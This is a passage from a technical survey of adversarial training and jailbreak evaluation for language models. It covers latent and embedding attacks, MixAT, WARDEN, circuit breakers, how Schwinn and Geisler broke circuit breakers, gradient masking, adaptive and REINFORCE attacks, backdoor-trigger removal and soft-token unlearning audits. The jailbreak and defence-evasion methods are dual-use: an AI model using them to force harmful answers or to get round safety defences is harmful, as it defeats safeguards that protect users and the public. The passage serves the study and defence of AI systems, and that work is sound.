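Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. It now looks for the change that makes a harmful answer ŷ most likely:

minimise −log p(ŷ | g(f(x) + δ)) over δ

The attack changes only the prompt's hidden states, by a limited amount in each layer. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, so the researchers chose four roughly evenly spaced layers, such as 8, 16, 24 and 30. Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

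They combined targeted latent attacks with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues. For Llama 3 8B, they compared this combination with refusal training that used the same kind of toward and away losses but no attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
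| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

(Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.)

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, refusal training without attacks produced most of the improvement, except against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues, by contrast, found no improvement from training without attacks. The two teams used different models, losses and data. Sheshadri and colleagues generated a large variety of requests and refusals, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues trained on HarmBench requests with a single refusal sentence. To tell whether the attacks caused an improvement, a developer therefore needs to train a second model on the same data without attacks.

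The Llama 3 comparison also can't show how much the latent attacks contributed, because the final model was trained against both embedding and latent attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the researchers also tested training against embedding attacks alone, and adding latent attacks gave the best robustness on average. The model trained against both matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, and its training took over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

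Targeted latent training also removed hidden triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. They assumed that a developer knows roughly what the bad answers look like but doesn't know the keyword. They measured safety with a separate model that gives harmless answers higher scores. For one model, answers after the keyword scored −12.9 on average. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7, much closer to the score of about 4.4 for answers without the keyword after ordinary preference training.

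Their results on unlearning were more modest. After a model had apparently forgotten hazardous knowledge, they retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models without latent training and 59.9% in models with it.

### Mixing attacks and weighting hard examples

If training on small balls around the original request leaves the model vulnerable to rewritten requests, a developer can also train on balls around rewritten requests. MixAT does this with PAP, a method in which a language model rephrases a request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. The embedding attack starts from such a paraphrase in half of the training batches and from the original request, as in CAT, in the other half. Generating the paraphrases costs less than a dollar per training run.

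*MixAT* evaluated models by the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks, including simply asking, succeeded. This is stricter than averaging over attacks, because different attacks often work on different requests. The table shows the results for three models, each tested on 40 requests. The researchers trained the CAT and latent-training models themselves.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
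|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 97.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG texts | 7.5% | 15% | 5% |

The latent-training results may be too pessimistic. The Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had a rate of 40%, but the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the published code. On Zephyr, another variant of latent training reached 52.5% but greatly reduced the model's general ability.

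Neither paraphrases nor embedding attacks worked well alone. Training on both in separate batches reduced the rate to 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Applying the embedding attack to the paraphrase lowered it further, though on Zephyr by only three requests.

MixAT improved on CAT mostly against attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against CAT and 2.5% against MixAT, although the only paraphrases in MixAT's training came from PAP. GCG, however, succeeded more often against MixAT (22.5%) than against CAT (7.5%) on this model. Replacing a tenth of MixAT's training examples with GCG texts reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but increased training time for Llama 3 on one GPU from under two hours to almost 13. So the model still became most robust to the kinds of attack used in its training.

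Recomputing the attacks during training also mattered. When the researchers computed all attacks on the original model in advance, the share of requests broken by at least one attack doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper gives Zephyr's result with ordinary MixAT as 12.5% here and 15% in its main table.)

WARDEN, a method from 2026, leaves the attack alone and changes how training combines the losses of different examples. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average them, so a rare example on which the model fails badly has little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead minimise the worst average over all reweightings of the examples that stay close to equal weights. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the problem then simplifies to minimising

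λr + (λ + κ) · log [(1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ / (λ + κ))]

over the model's weights and λ ≥ 0. Here ℓᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i, r limits how uneven the weights may be, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example influences the update in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ / (λ + κ)). Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If λ + κ = 10, the hardest example gets 29% of the weight, hardly more than an equal share. If λ + κ = 1, it gets 71%.

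The best version of WARDEN recalculates λ for every batch. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO, and from 10% to 5.8% when added to CAT. A variant that gradually learns λ reduced the rate for MixAT on Zephyr from 1.25% to 0%, but the initial rate was so low that there was little room to measure any benefit. With λ fixed at 5, the rate for CAPO on Mistral was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without WARDEN. Allowing very uneven weights also weakened the defence, probably because training concentrated on a few examples.

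Zhang and colleagues used 40 test requests and four attacks: direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not test PAIR, the attack that CAT had most trouble with. In one case, on Zephyr, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate to 12.1%, compared with 22.6% for CAPO, but the share of harmless test requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples can't protect a model against attacks very different from those in training.

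### Why training on embeddings might protect against text

These experiments don't explain why a model that learns to withstand small changes to its embeddings should also withstand texts whose embeddings are far from the original ones. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) analyse this question in a model simple enough for a proof.

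The model receives a prompt containing N worked examples and a new x, for which it must predict y. Each example is a pair (x, y) with y = w · x, where the vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer the rule from the examples. An embedding matrix W first converts each x into a vector, as in a language model, and a single simplified transformer layer then computes the prediction. During training, the attacker can move each embedded example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker can instead move the last M examples, which play the role of an attack suffix, by up to ρ before the embedding step.

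Fu and Wang prove that the model's expected error under the test attack is at most of the order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them. The bound gets smaller as ε grows, so training with larger changes to the embeddings should protect better against changes to the input.

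The effect of the radius ε depends on the scale of the embeddings, and is large only when ε is comparable to the smallest singular value, σₘᵢₙ. If σₘᵢₙ = 1 and the singular values stay the same, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 reduces the first part of the bound by less than 0.001%, while raising ε to 1 halves that part.

The proof assumes that the transformer layer is linear apart from multiplying its inputs together, that its weights start from a special configuration, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Fu and Wang also analyse a simpler loss that is never smaller than the real one. The most important difference from language models is that the inputs x are continuous vectors, so the attacker at test time makes bounded changes to their values instead of replacing tokens. The theory therefore explains how robustness can pass through an embedding matrix, but not whether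 robustness within a small ball around an embedding extends to distant tokens.

Their experiments on language models kept the radius at 0.05, so they don't test the main prediction. Xhonneux and colleagues had varied the radius when training Gemma with CAPO. Larger radii made the model harder to attack with GCG, as the theory predicts, but also reduced its general ability. Their most extreme settings produced models that were robust but no longer useful.

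The bound also suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT's loss for differences between the singular values, and called the new method ER-CAT. They tested six models against six attacks and measured the models' general ability by how often a judge model preferred their answers to an older model's.

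ER-CAT had mixed results compared with CAT. On Llama 2 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little change in the quality of the answers. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%, but the judge preferred the model's answers 65.1% of the time, up from 36.7%. On Llama 3.1 8B, that rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

It is also unclear whether the penalty caused these differences. ER-CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect on the two models Fu and Wang tried. They didn't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

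## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Circuit breakers seemed to resist embedding attacks until Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack and raised its success rate on Llama 3 from 9.6% to 100%. The first results already showed signs that the attack was weak, and simple checks can reveal the same problem in other evaluations.

### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted a defence that didn't depend on knowing the attack. They reasoned that whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model has to pass through internal states associated with harmful text to write a harmful answer. They therefore trained the model to have different internal states on such text.

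Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let h₀(s) be the copy's hidden state on a harmful text s, and h(s) the state of the model in training. The rerouting loss is

Lₛ = max(0, cos(h₀(s), h(s)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the original state is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. At (0, 1) the vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning the state further round gains nothing, because the loss can't go below zero. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so an interrupted answer may break down into stuttering rather than become a polite refusal.

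For a harmless text r, a retain loss keeps the new state close to the old one:

Lᵣ = ‖h₀(r) − h(r)‖

At step t of T, training minimises

α(1 − t/2T) · Lₛ + α(t/2T) · Lᵣ

so the weight on rerouting falls from α to α/2, while the weight on retaining rises from zero to α/2. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 for Mistral 7B and 10 for Llama 3 8B. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small additional weight matrices in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100.

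An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to HarmBench's. Llama 3 refuses harmful requests, so it may never enter the states that training is meant to change. The researchers therefore deleted the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. The harmless texts came from UltraChat and from XSTest, a set of innocent requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama 3, the researchers also added examples of proper refusals so that training wouldn't damage its existing ones.

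### Warning signs in the first evaluation

Unlike adversarial training, this procedure uses no attacks, so every attack in the evaluation was new to the model. The table shows some of the attack success rates Zou and colleagues measured on HarmBench requests. Their embedding attack added free vectors to the request and optimised them to make the model begin its response affirmatively.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | with circuit breakers |
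|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

The embedding attack had access to the gradients and no limit on how far its vectors could move. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) advises researchers who attack image classifiers to expect 100% success from an unlimited attack and to suspect the attack if it falls short. This has not been proven to hold for harmful answers from a language model, but Schwinn and colleagues had already reached 100% on several models. A rate of 9.6% was therefore more likely to come from a weak attack than from a uniquely robust model.

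Two other results also suggested that the attack was weak. On Llama 3, it failed on about a fifth of the requests even without circuit breakers. On Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR, which can only send text, did better than the embedding attack. The comparison is imperfect because PAIR rewrites the whole request, while the embedding attack only adds vectors to it. Still, an attacker who can choose any vectors should rarely do worse than one limited to words.

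### The re-evaluation, change by change

Schwinn and Geisler kept the original step size but replaced the optimiser with the signed-gradient update, which Schwinn and colleagues had found to be the most stable of the ones they tried.

Schwinn and Geisler also changed the attack's starting point. The original attack started from the embeddings of a repeated letter. It could force the target opening, but the model then kept repeating that letter. When the attack started from an ordinary English instruction instead, the model more often continued with a real answer. A plot of the loss would not have revealed this problem, because the model did produce the opening correctly.

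With these two changes, about half of the attacks still failed when the researchers generated one answer per request. As a third change, they generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful.

| Attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
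| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler reported the first two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The effect of the third is easier to understand. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, 20 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98.8% of the time. So an attack could reach a 100% success rate even if the defence kept most individual answers harmless.

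Sampling several answers helps other attacks too. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeatedly sampling answers during existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%. It concludes that evaluations based on the single most likely answer overestimate robustness. It also finds that many common optimisation strategies have little effect on how harmful the answers are, so in some cases extra samples may be a better use of computing time than extra optimisation steps.

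Later evaluations of circuit breakers fell between these extremes. Simko and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with six configurations and succeeded on 29% of requests. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* applied circuit breakers to two other models and measured attack success rates of 65.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.7% on Gemma 2 9B. The rate on Gemma without circuit breakers was 95.3%, so in that test they gave almost no protection against embedding attacks.

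### Hidden gradients

The original attack on circuit breakers could reach its target opening. Other attacks fail earlier, because following the gradient doesn't bring them closer to their target. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients aren't useful for finding them. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

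Suppose a defence in the toy model rounds each coordinate of the filler's embedding to the nearest whole number before the network uses it. The attacker starts at (1, 0), where a tiny movement doesn't change the rounded embedding, so the gradient is zero and the loss stays at 2.232 however many steps the attacker takes. But the model is still vulnerable, because every point that rounds to (0, 1) gives "Sure" a probability of 0.881 and lowers the loss to 0.232.

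Athalye and colleagues get past defences like this by running the model normally in the forward pass and replacing the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For rounding, the attacker can simply ignore the step in the backward pass. This restores the gradient of (1.76, −1.76), and one step of the same size as before gives (0.30, 0.70), which rounds to (0, 1). PEZ does the same when it computes the gradient at a real token and applies it to the unrounded vector.

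Gradients can also become useless if the defence uses randomness, since each run gives a different gradient. Attackers can average the gradient over many runs. In very long computations, gradients may become extremely small or extremely large, and the attacker then has to rewrite the problem using different variables.

Developers can hide gradients without meaning to. A model trained against a weak attack may learn misleading gradients near the training examples, which stop that attack but not a stronger one. This is a risk for methods like CAT, whose training attack takes only ten steps. An evaluator who tests such a model with the same ten-step attack can't tell whether it is robust or has only learned to defeat that attack.

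### Checking the optimiser

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues compiled a checklist of mistakes that had led researchers to overestimate image defences. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check and that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all. Most of the checks also apply to embedding attacks.

The easiest check is to plot the loss against the number of steps for a few requests. The loss should mostly fall and then level off. If it jumps up and down, the steps are probably too large. If it hardly moves, the gradient may be hidden, but the steps may also be too small or the code may contain an error, such as a plus sign where the update needs a minus. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, reports average final losses just under 0.001, reached after about 110 steps. These attacks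 clearly succeeded in minimising the loss, although a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests a detector that flags a prompt as a jailbreak if it scores above zero. An embedding attack on 20 prompts lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675 in 100 steps. The paper attributes this to the detector's large safety margin and to the way it smooths out local changes. That may be right, but hidden gradients or a poor step size could also have kept the score nearly flat. The attack could move the whole prompt by a distance of at most 0.5. Its optimiser, Adam, changes each coordinate by about 0.01 in the first step, so on a prompt with 10,000 coordinates that step alone would cover a distance of 1, twice the limit. Testing smaller steps and a range of larger distance limits would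 help to show which explanation is right.

Step sizes that are too small cause a different problem with the signed update, because they limit how far each coordinate can move. With 200 steps of 0.001, no coordinate can move more than 0.2, even if the attack sets no explicit limit. If many coordinates are still moving in the same direction when the attack ends, the evaluator should allow more steps or larger ones. Carlini and colleagues note that settings like these can change the success rate by an order of magnitude.

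They also recommend doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the first run was too short. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and one image defence took a million steps to break. Because embedding attacks can overfit, the evaluator should compare the best answers found so far rather than the final ones.

An attack can also get stuck in one region, so Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least ten random starting points. Suppose only one start in five leads to a harmful answer for a given request. An evaluator who tries one start will miss that answer 80% of the time, while one who tries ten will miss it 11% of the time. If results differ greatly between starts, more starts would probably raise the success rate further. Random starts might not have exposed the problem with circuit breakers, though, because it was starting from meaningful text that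 helped there.

### Larger radii, weaker attacks and a control

Increasing the radius of a bounded attack should never reduce its success rate, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed. With a large enough radius, the rate should approach 100%. If it levels off well below that, the optimiser is failing to find changes that work. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks image classifiers for use in elections, one attack could change every pixel to any value, yet a classifier still got 16% of the images right. The researchers took this as a sign of gradient masking, which also affected a related attack, APGD. They focused on improving APGD and left the first attack unchanged.

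An attack on a language model may also have a success rate below 100% at a large radius because the model can produce only nonsense once its input has moved far enough. An image classifier always outputs a label, and any wrong label counts as a success. The evaluator of a language model should therefore check the loss too. If the loss stays high at every radius, hidden gradients are a likely cause. If it is low but the answers are useless, the vectors are probably damaging the text, as they did with circuit breakers. The evaluator should also rule out other limits on the attack, such as the gradient threshold in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*.

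Comparisons with weaker attacks can also show that a defence is masking its gradients. Many steps should work better than one, following the gradient should work better than trying random points, and attacks that use gradients should usually beat those that don't. If the weaker attack wins, the stronger one is probably following a misleading gradient. The evaluator should compare the attacks on each request, because an average can hide requests on which only the weaker attack succeeds.

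Attacks computed on another model are useful here because they don't depend on the defended model's gradients. For a defence added by fine-tuning, the obvious choice is the original model. If the fine-tuning didn't change the embedding table, the evaluator can feed the same vectors to both models. If vectors optimised on the original model break the defended model more often than vectors optimised on the defended model itself, then the attack using the defended model's gradients missed solutions that exist.

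The original model also serves as a control. An attack that often fails on it is too weak to test the defence. Carlini and colleagues also recommend weakening any defence whose strength is adjustable and confirming that the model becomes vulnerable. For circuit breakers, this would mean retraining with a small α. They also advise testing any new attack on defences already known to be broken. The published circuit-breaker models are now suitable for this, since a version of the embedding attack that succeeds on only 10% of requests is clearly failing to find solutions that exist.

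### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack can pass all these checks and still be wrong for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen image defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all the developers had tried attacks designed for their own defences. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without considering how theirs differed. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used existing techniques and were simpler than the developers' own, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

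*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same weakness in evaluations of language models, where developers who use optimisation attacks typically apply GCG or another general method unchanged. The researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

As an alternative to circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to stop the model's answer when its hidden states looked harmful. The better of two probes reduced the success rate of the embedding attack on Llama 3 from 80.4% to 12.2%. But the attack was optimised only to make the model answer, not to evade the probe, and the researchers acknowledge that this was a weaker test. An adaptive attack would add the probe's score to the loss and lower both together.

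### When the target answer is the problem

Tramèr and colleagues also found that even a perfect optimiser may produce an attack that fails if the loss is inconsistent, which means that a better loss value doesn't always give a stronger attack. The token-forcing loss is inconsistent because it measures how likely one particular opening to the answer is, rather than how harmful the whole answer will be.

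Suppose that in the toy model the reply "Of course" has the same score as "Sure" and also leads to "pear", and that a defence subtracts 10 from the score of "Sure" alone. One gradient step towards "Sure, pear" raises the probability of "Of course" from 12% to 69%, so the attack has worked. But the step lowers the loss only from 12.2 to 10.5, so an evaluator who looked only at the loss would think the defence was still resisting strongly.

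An attack can also make the target opening likely without producing a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the target opening a probability of over 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

The choice of target opening mattered in attacks on circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had used gradients to optimise attacks that made the model begin its response with phrases such as "Sure, here is". A few days after the models were released, other researchers tried different openings on one harmful request. Their fourth attempt, which made the model begin with the first item of a numbered list, worked. A critic objected that they had chosen the opening and tested it on the same request, so the result didn't show how much harder circuit breakers make an attack in general. That criticism is fair, but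 the result does show that failing with the usual opening is not enough to call a request safe. The critic also suggested training against other openings. The researchers replied that there are many possible openings and that they had seen no model come close to resisting them all.

An attacker can avoid choosing an opening by optimising for harmfulness itself. The REINFORCE attack maximises

E[R(y)]

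where y is an answer drawn from the model and R(y) is a score between 0 and 1, which a judge model gives for how harmful the answer is. The attack can't compute the gradient of this average exactly, so it samples K answers and uses

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where x is the attacked prompt and R̄ᵢ is the average score of the other K − 1 answers. Suppose the toy model answers "Sorry", "Sure, but no" and "Of course, pear", and the judge gives them scores of 0, 0 and 1. Their weights are then −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The attack makes the third answer more likely and the other two less likely, although nobody specified "Of course" as the target.

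At the start of an attack, the model usually refuses every time, so the scores can't guide the attack. The researchers therefore include the usual affirmative opening as one of the answers. The others are the model's most likely answer, a random one and, once the attack has found a harmful answer, the most likely harmful one. In one run on Llama 3, the loss on the affirmative opening fell at first but rose again after the most likely answer became harmful. Someone who saw only that loss might have concluded that the attack was getting worse.

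The researchers changed little in GCG other than the objective, so the objective accounts for most of the difference in success rates. The table shows results on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG with affirmative opening | GCG with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

On Llama 3, even generating candidate token replacements at random and selecting among them with the new objective worked much better than ordinary GCG. The objective helped less with PGD, which optimises weights over the vocabulary. PGD's success rate on Llama 2 rose only from 17% to 22%.

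The paper's abstract gives a larger increase for circuit breakers, from 2% to 50%. To get the 50% figure, the researchers replaced the affirmative opening with harmful answers they had already obtained from the ordinary Llama 3. They had such answers only for requests on which the earlier attack had succeeded, so the 50% refers to an easier set of requests than the 2%. AdvPrefix, which selects openings to suit the model, reached 14% with the ordinary loss, so a better opening helped, but less than the new objective did.

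The same judge guided the GCG with REINFORCE attack and scored its results, so some of the attack's successes may be answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers saw no systematic sign of this in a random sample of answers.

### The defenders' reply

Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an "unrealistically strong threat model" for language models. This is fair for hosted models whose users can send only text.

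But Zou and colleagues had also used the low success rates as evidence for their defence, describing attacks on embeddings and hidden states as proxies for worst-case assumptions about the attacker. Developers may choose not to defend against an attack, but if they publish a success rate for it, other researchers can reasonably check that rate. Carlini and colleagues ask only that such a check stay within the limits the developers set, and Schwinn and Geisler gave their attacker no access that the original attacker lacked.

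The REINFORCE result is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because the attack produces a prompt that anyone could type. It also shows that circuit breakers help. The same attack succeeded on 73% of requests against the ordinary Llama 3, so the defence prevented about two-thirds of those successes. However, it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

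## What a successful attack does and does not prove

An attack can also be too strong, because an optimiser with enough freedom can make a model write text it has never seen. An evaluator who concludes that the model "knew" such text is mistaken. This error matters most in tests of unlearning, which are meant to show what information a model still contains.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a copyrighted book, from a trained model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if the data had never been in its training set. Retraining without the data would achieve this but usually costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing model instead. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) distinguishes removing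 information from hiding it. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. If the weights would differ, the model still contains the year, and some attack might recover it.

### Recovering facts about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. For each question, GPT-4 also wrote an affirmative opening to the reply that did not contain the answer, and the attack minimised the loss on this opening. The attack ran for 100 steps, and a question counted as answered if the correct keyword appeared in the reply at any step.

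| Model and test | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original model, one reply | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one reply | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random replies, no attack | 27.8% |
| Individual attack, one vector | 20.0% |
| Universal attack, one vector | 25.5% |
| Universal attack, one vector, reading all layers | 30.9% |
| The same, on questions not used in the attack | 28.6% |

The model answered the question about the godfather by inventing a Harry in a different novel, but it named Sirius Black when attacked.

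Random sampling did nearly as well as the attack, so much of the recovery came from asking 100 times. It is fairer to compare individual replies. Of the attacked replies that began with the target opening, 9.7% were correct, compared with 3.6% of the random ones. The attack therefore helped, but less than the jump from 3.6% to 30.9% suggests. Using more vectors made the attack worse, which Schwinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

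They also ran tests on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. They trained Llama 2 on the biographies, used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of the data, and attacked it with the same generic opening for every question. ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack to between 0.49 and 0.54 with one.

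Neither experiment included a model that had never learned the facts. This matters less for the Harry Potter experiment, because a model is unlikely to guess the name of Hagrid's giant spider in 100 attempts. The TOFU scores are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer can still get a high score. If the correct answer is "Her father was a baker" and the model says "Her father was a lawyer", four of the five words match and the score is 0.8.

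### The same attack on models that never knew the facts

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) supplied such a control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They reasoned that if unlearning works, an answer should be harder to force out of an unlearned model than out of one that still has the information. They placed free vectors after each TOFU question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the complete answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

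They ran this test on models never trained on TOFU, models trained on TOFU, and models that had then unlearned part of it by one of seven methods. The methods included gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted facts, and training the model to say that it doesn't know. The table shows the average number of vectors needed.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
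| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No difference was statistically significant. The Llama 2 column is the safer control, since Meta released that model before TOFU existed. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The number of vectors therefore does not indicate whether a model has learned, forgotten or never encountered a fact. Chen and colleagues also tried to tell the models apart by training a classifier on the optimised vectors, but the classifier did not generalise to the unlearned models.

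An evaluator might object that the unlearning methods were simply bad, and several of them are. To rule out any stored knowledge, Chen and colleagues generated strings of random characters and optimised vectors to make the model write them, with no question in the prompt. One vector could force 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. At each length the attack succeeded on all five strings tested, though some runs needed restarting from another random point. (The paper sometimes calls these 150 and 400 "tokens", but the experiment counts characters.)

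### How much text fits into one vector

Each character came from a set of 94, so it carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits of information, and a string of 150 carries about 983 bits. An embedding in these models has 4,096 coordinates. If each is a 16-bit number, the embedding can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 67 times as many as the string carries.

A model can't use all of that room. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use. If a vector has d coordinates of b bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, the vector can determine at most

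L = d · b / log₂ V

arbitrary tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 3,860. The researchers froze the model and optimised one vector for each text until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. This worked for passages from books up to 1,568 tokens long, and for random words up to 792 tokens.

Many of the books were probably in the model's training data, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test on fan fiction published after the model's release. The limit was again 1,568 tokens. The model was not clearly better at reproducing text from its training data, so when it reproduces a text this way, an evaluator can't infer that the text was in that data.

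A vector can encode longer passages of ordinary prose than of random words because the model can already predict part of the prose. The vector has to supply only the rest, which came to between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for all three kinds of text. That is more than four times what Chen and colleagues' 150-character strings require. Even 400 random characters need only about 2,620 bits, so the ten vectors probably reflect the difficulty of the optimisation rather than limited capacity. The answers in TOFU are all shorter than 150 characters, which explains why Chen and colleagues' count of vectors couldn't separate the models.

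More vectors hold more text. Kuratov and colleagues stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the amount a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also stores whole texts in single vectors, by adding a new token to a frozen model's vocabulary and training only that token's embedding.

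### Where the answer comes from

Chen and colleagues included the whole answer in the target, so the attack optimised the embeddings to produce those exact words. Schwinn and colleagues used only an opening as the target, so their loss did not cover any of the answer itself.

In the toy model from the earlier sections, the filler's embedding determines whether the model outputs "Sorry" or "Sure", and "pear" then follows "Sure" because of the model's weights. An attacker who targets only "Sure" and gets "pear" has therefore learned something about the model. If the embedding had extra coordinates that could raise the score of any fruit, an attacker who targeted "Sure, fig" would learn nothing about the model from getting "fig", because the attack could have produced any fruit the attacker chose.

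The vectors an attack optimises depend on the model's weights, the question, the target and the random starting point. If neither the question nor the target reveals the answer, the vectors can contain it only if the weights do. A correct answer that nobody could have guessed is then good evidence that the model still has the information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, concludes more broadly from Chen and colleagues' experiment that adversarial embeddings inject the knowledge and cause false positives. This is true when the target contains the answer, but the experiment didn't test targets that were only generic openings.

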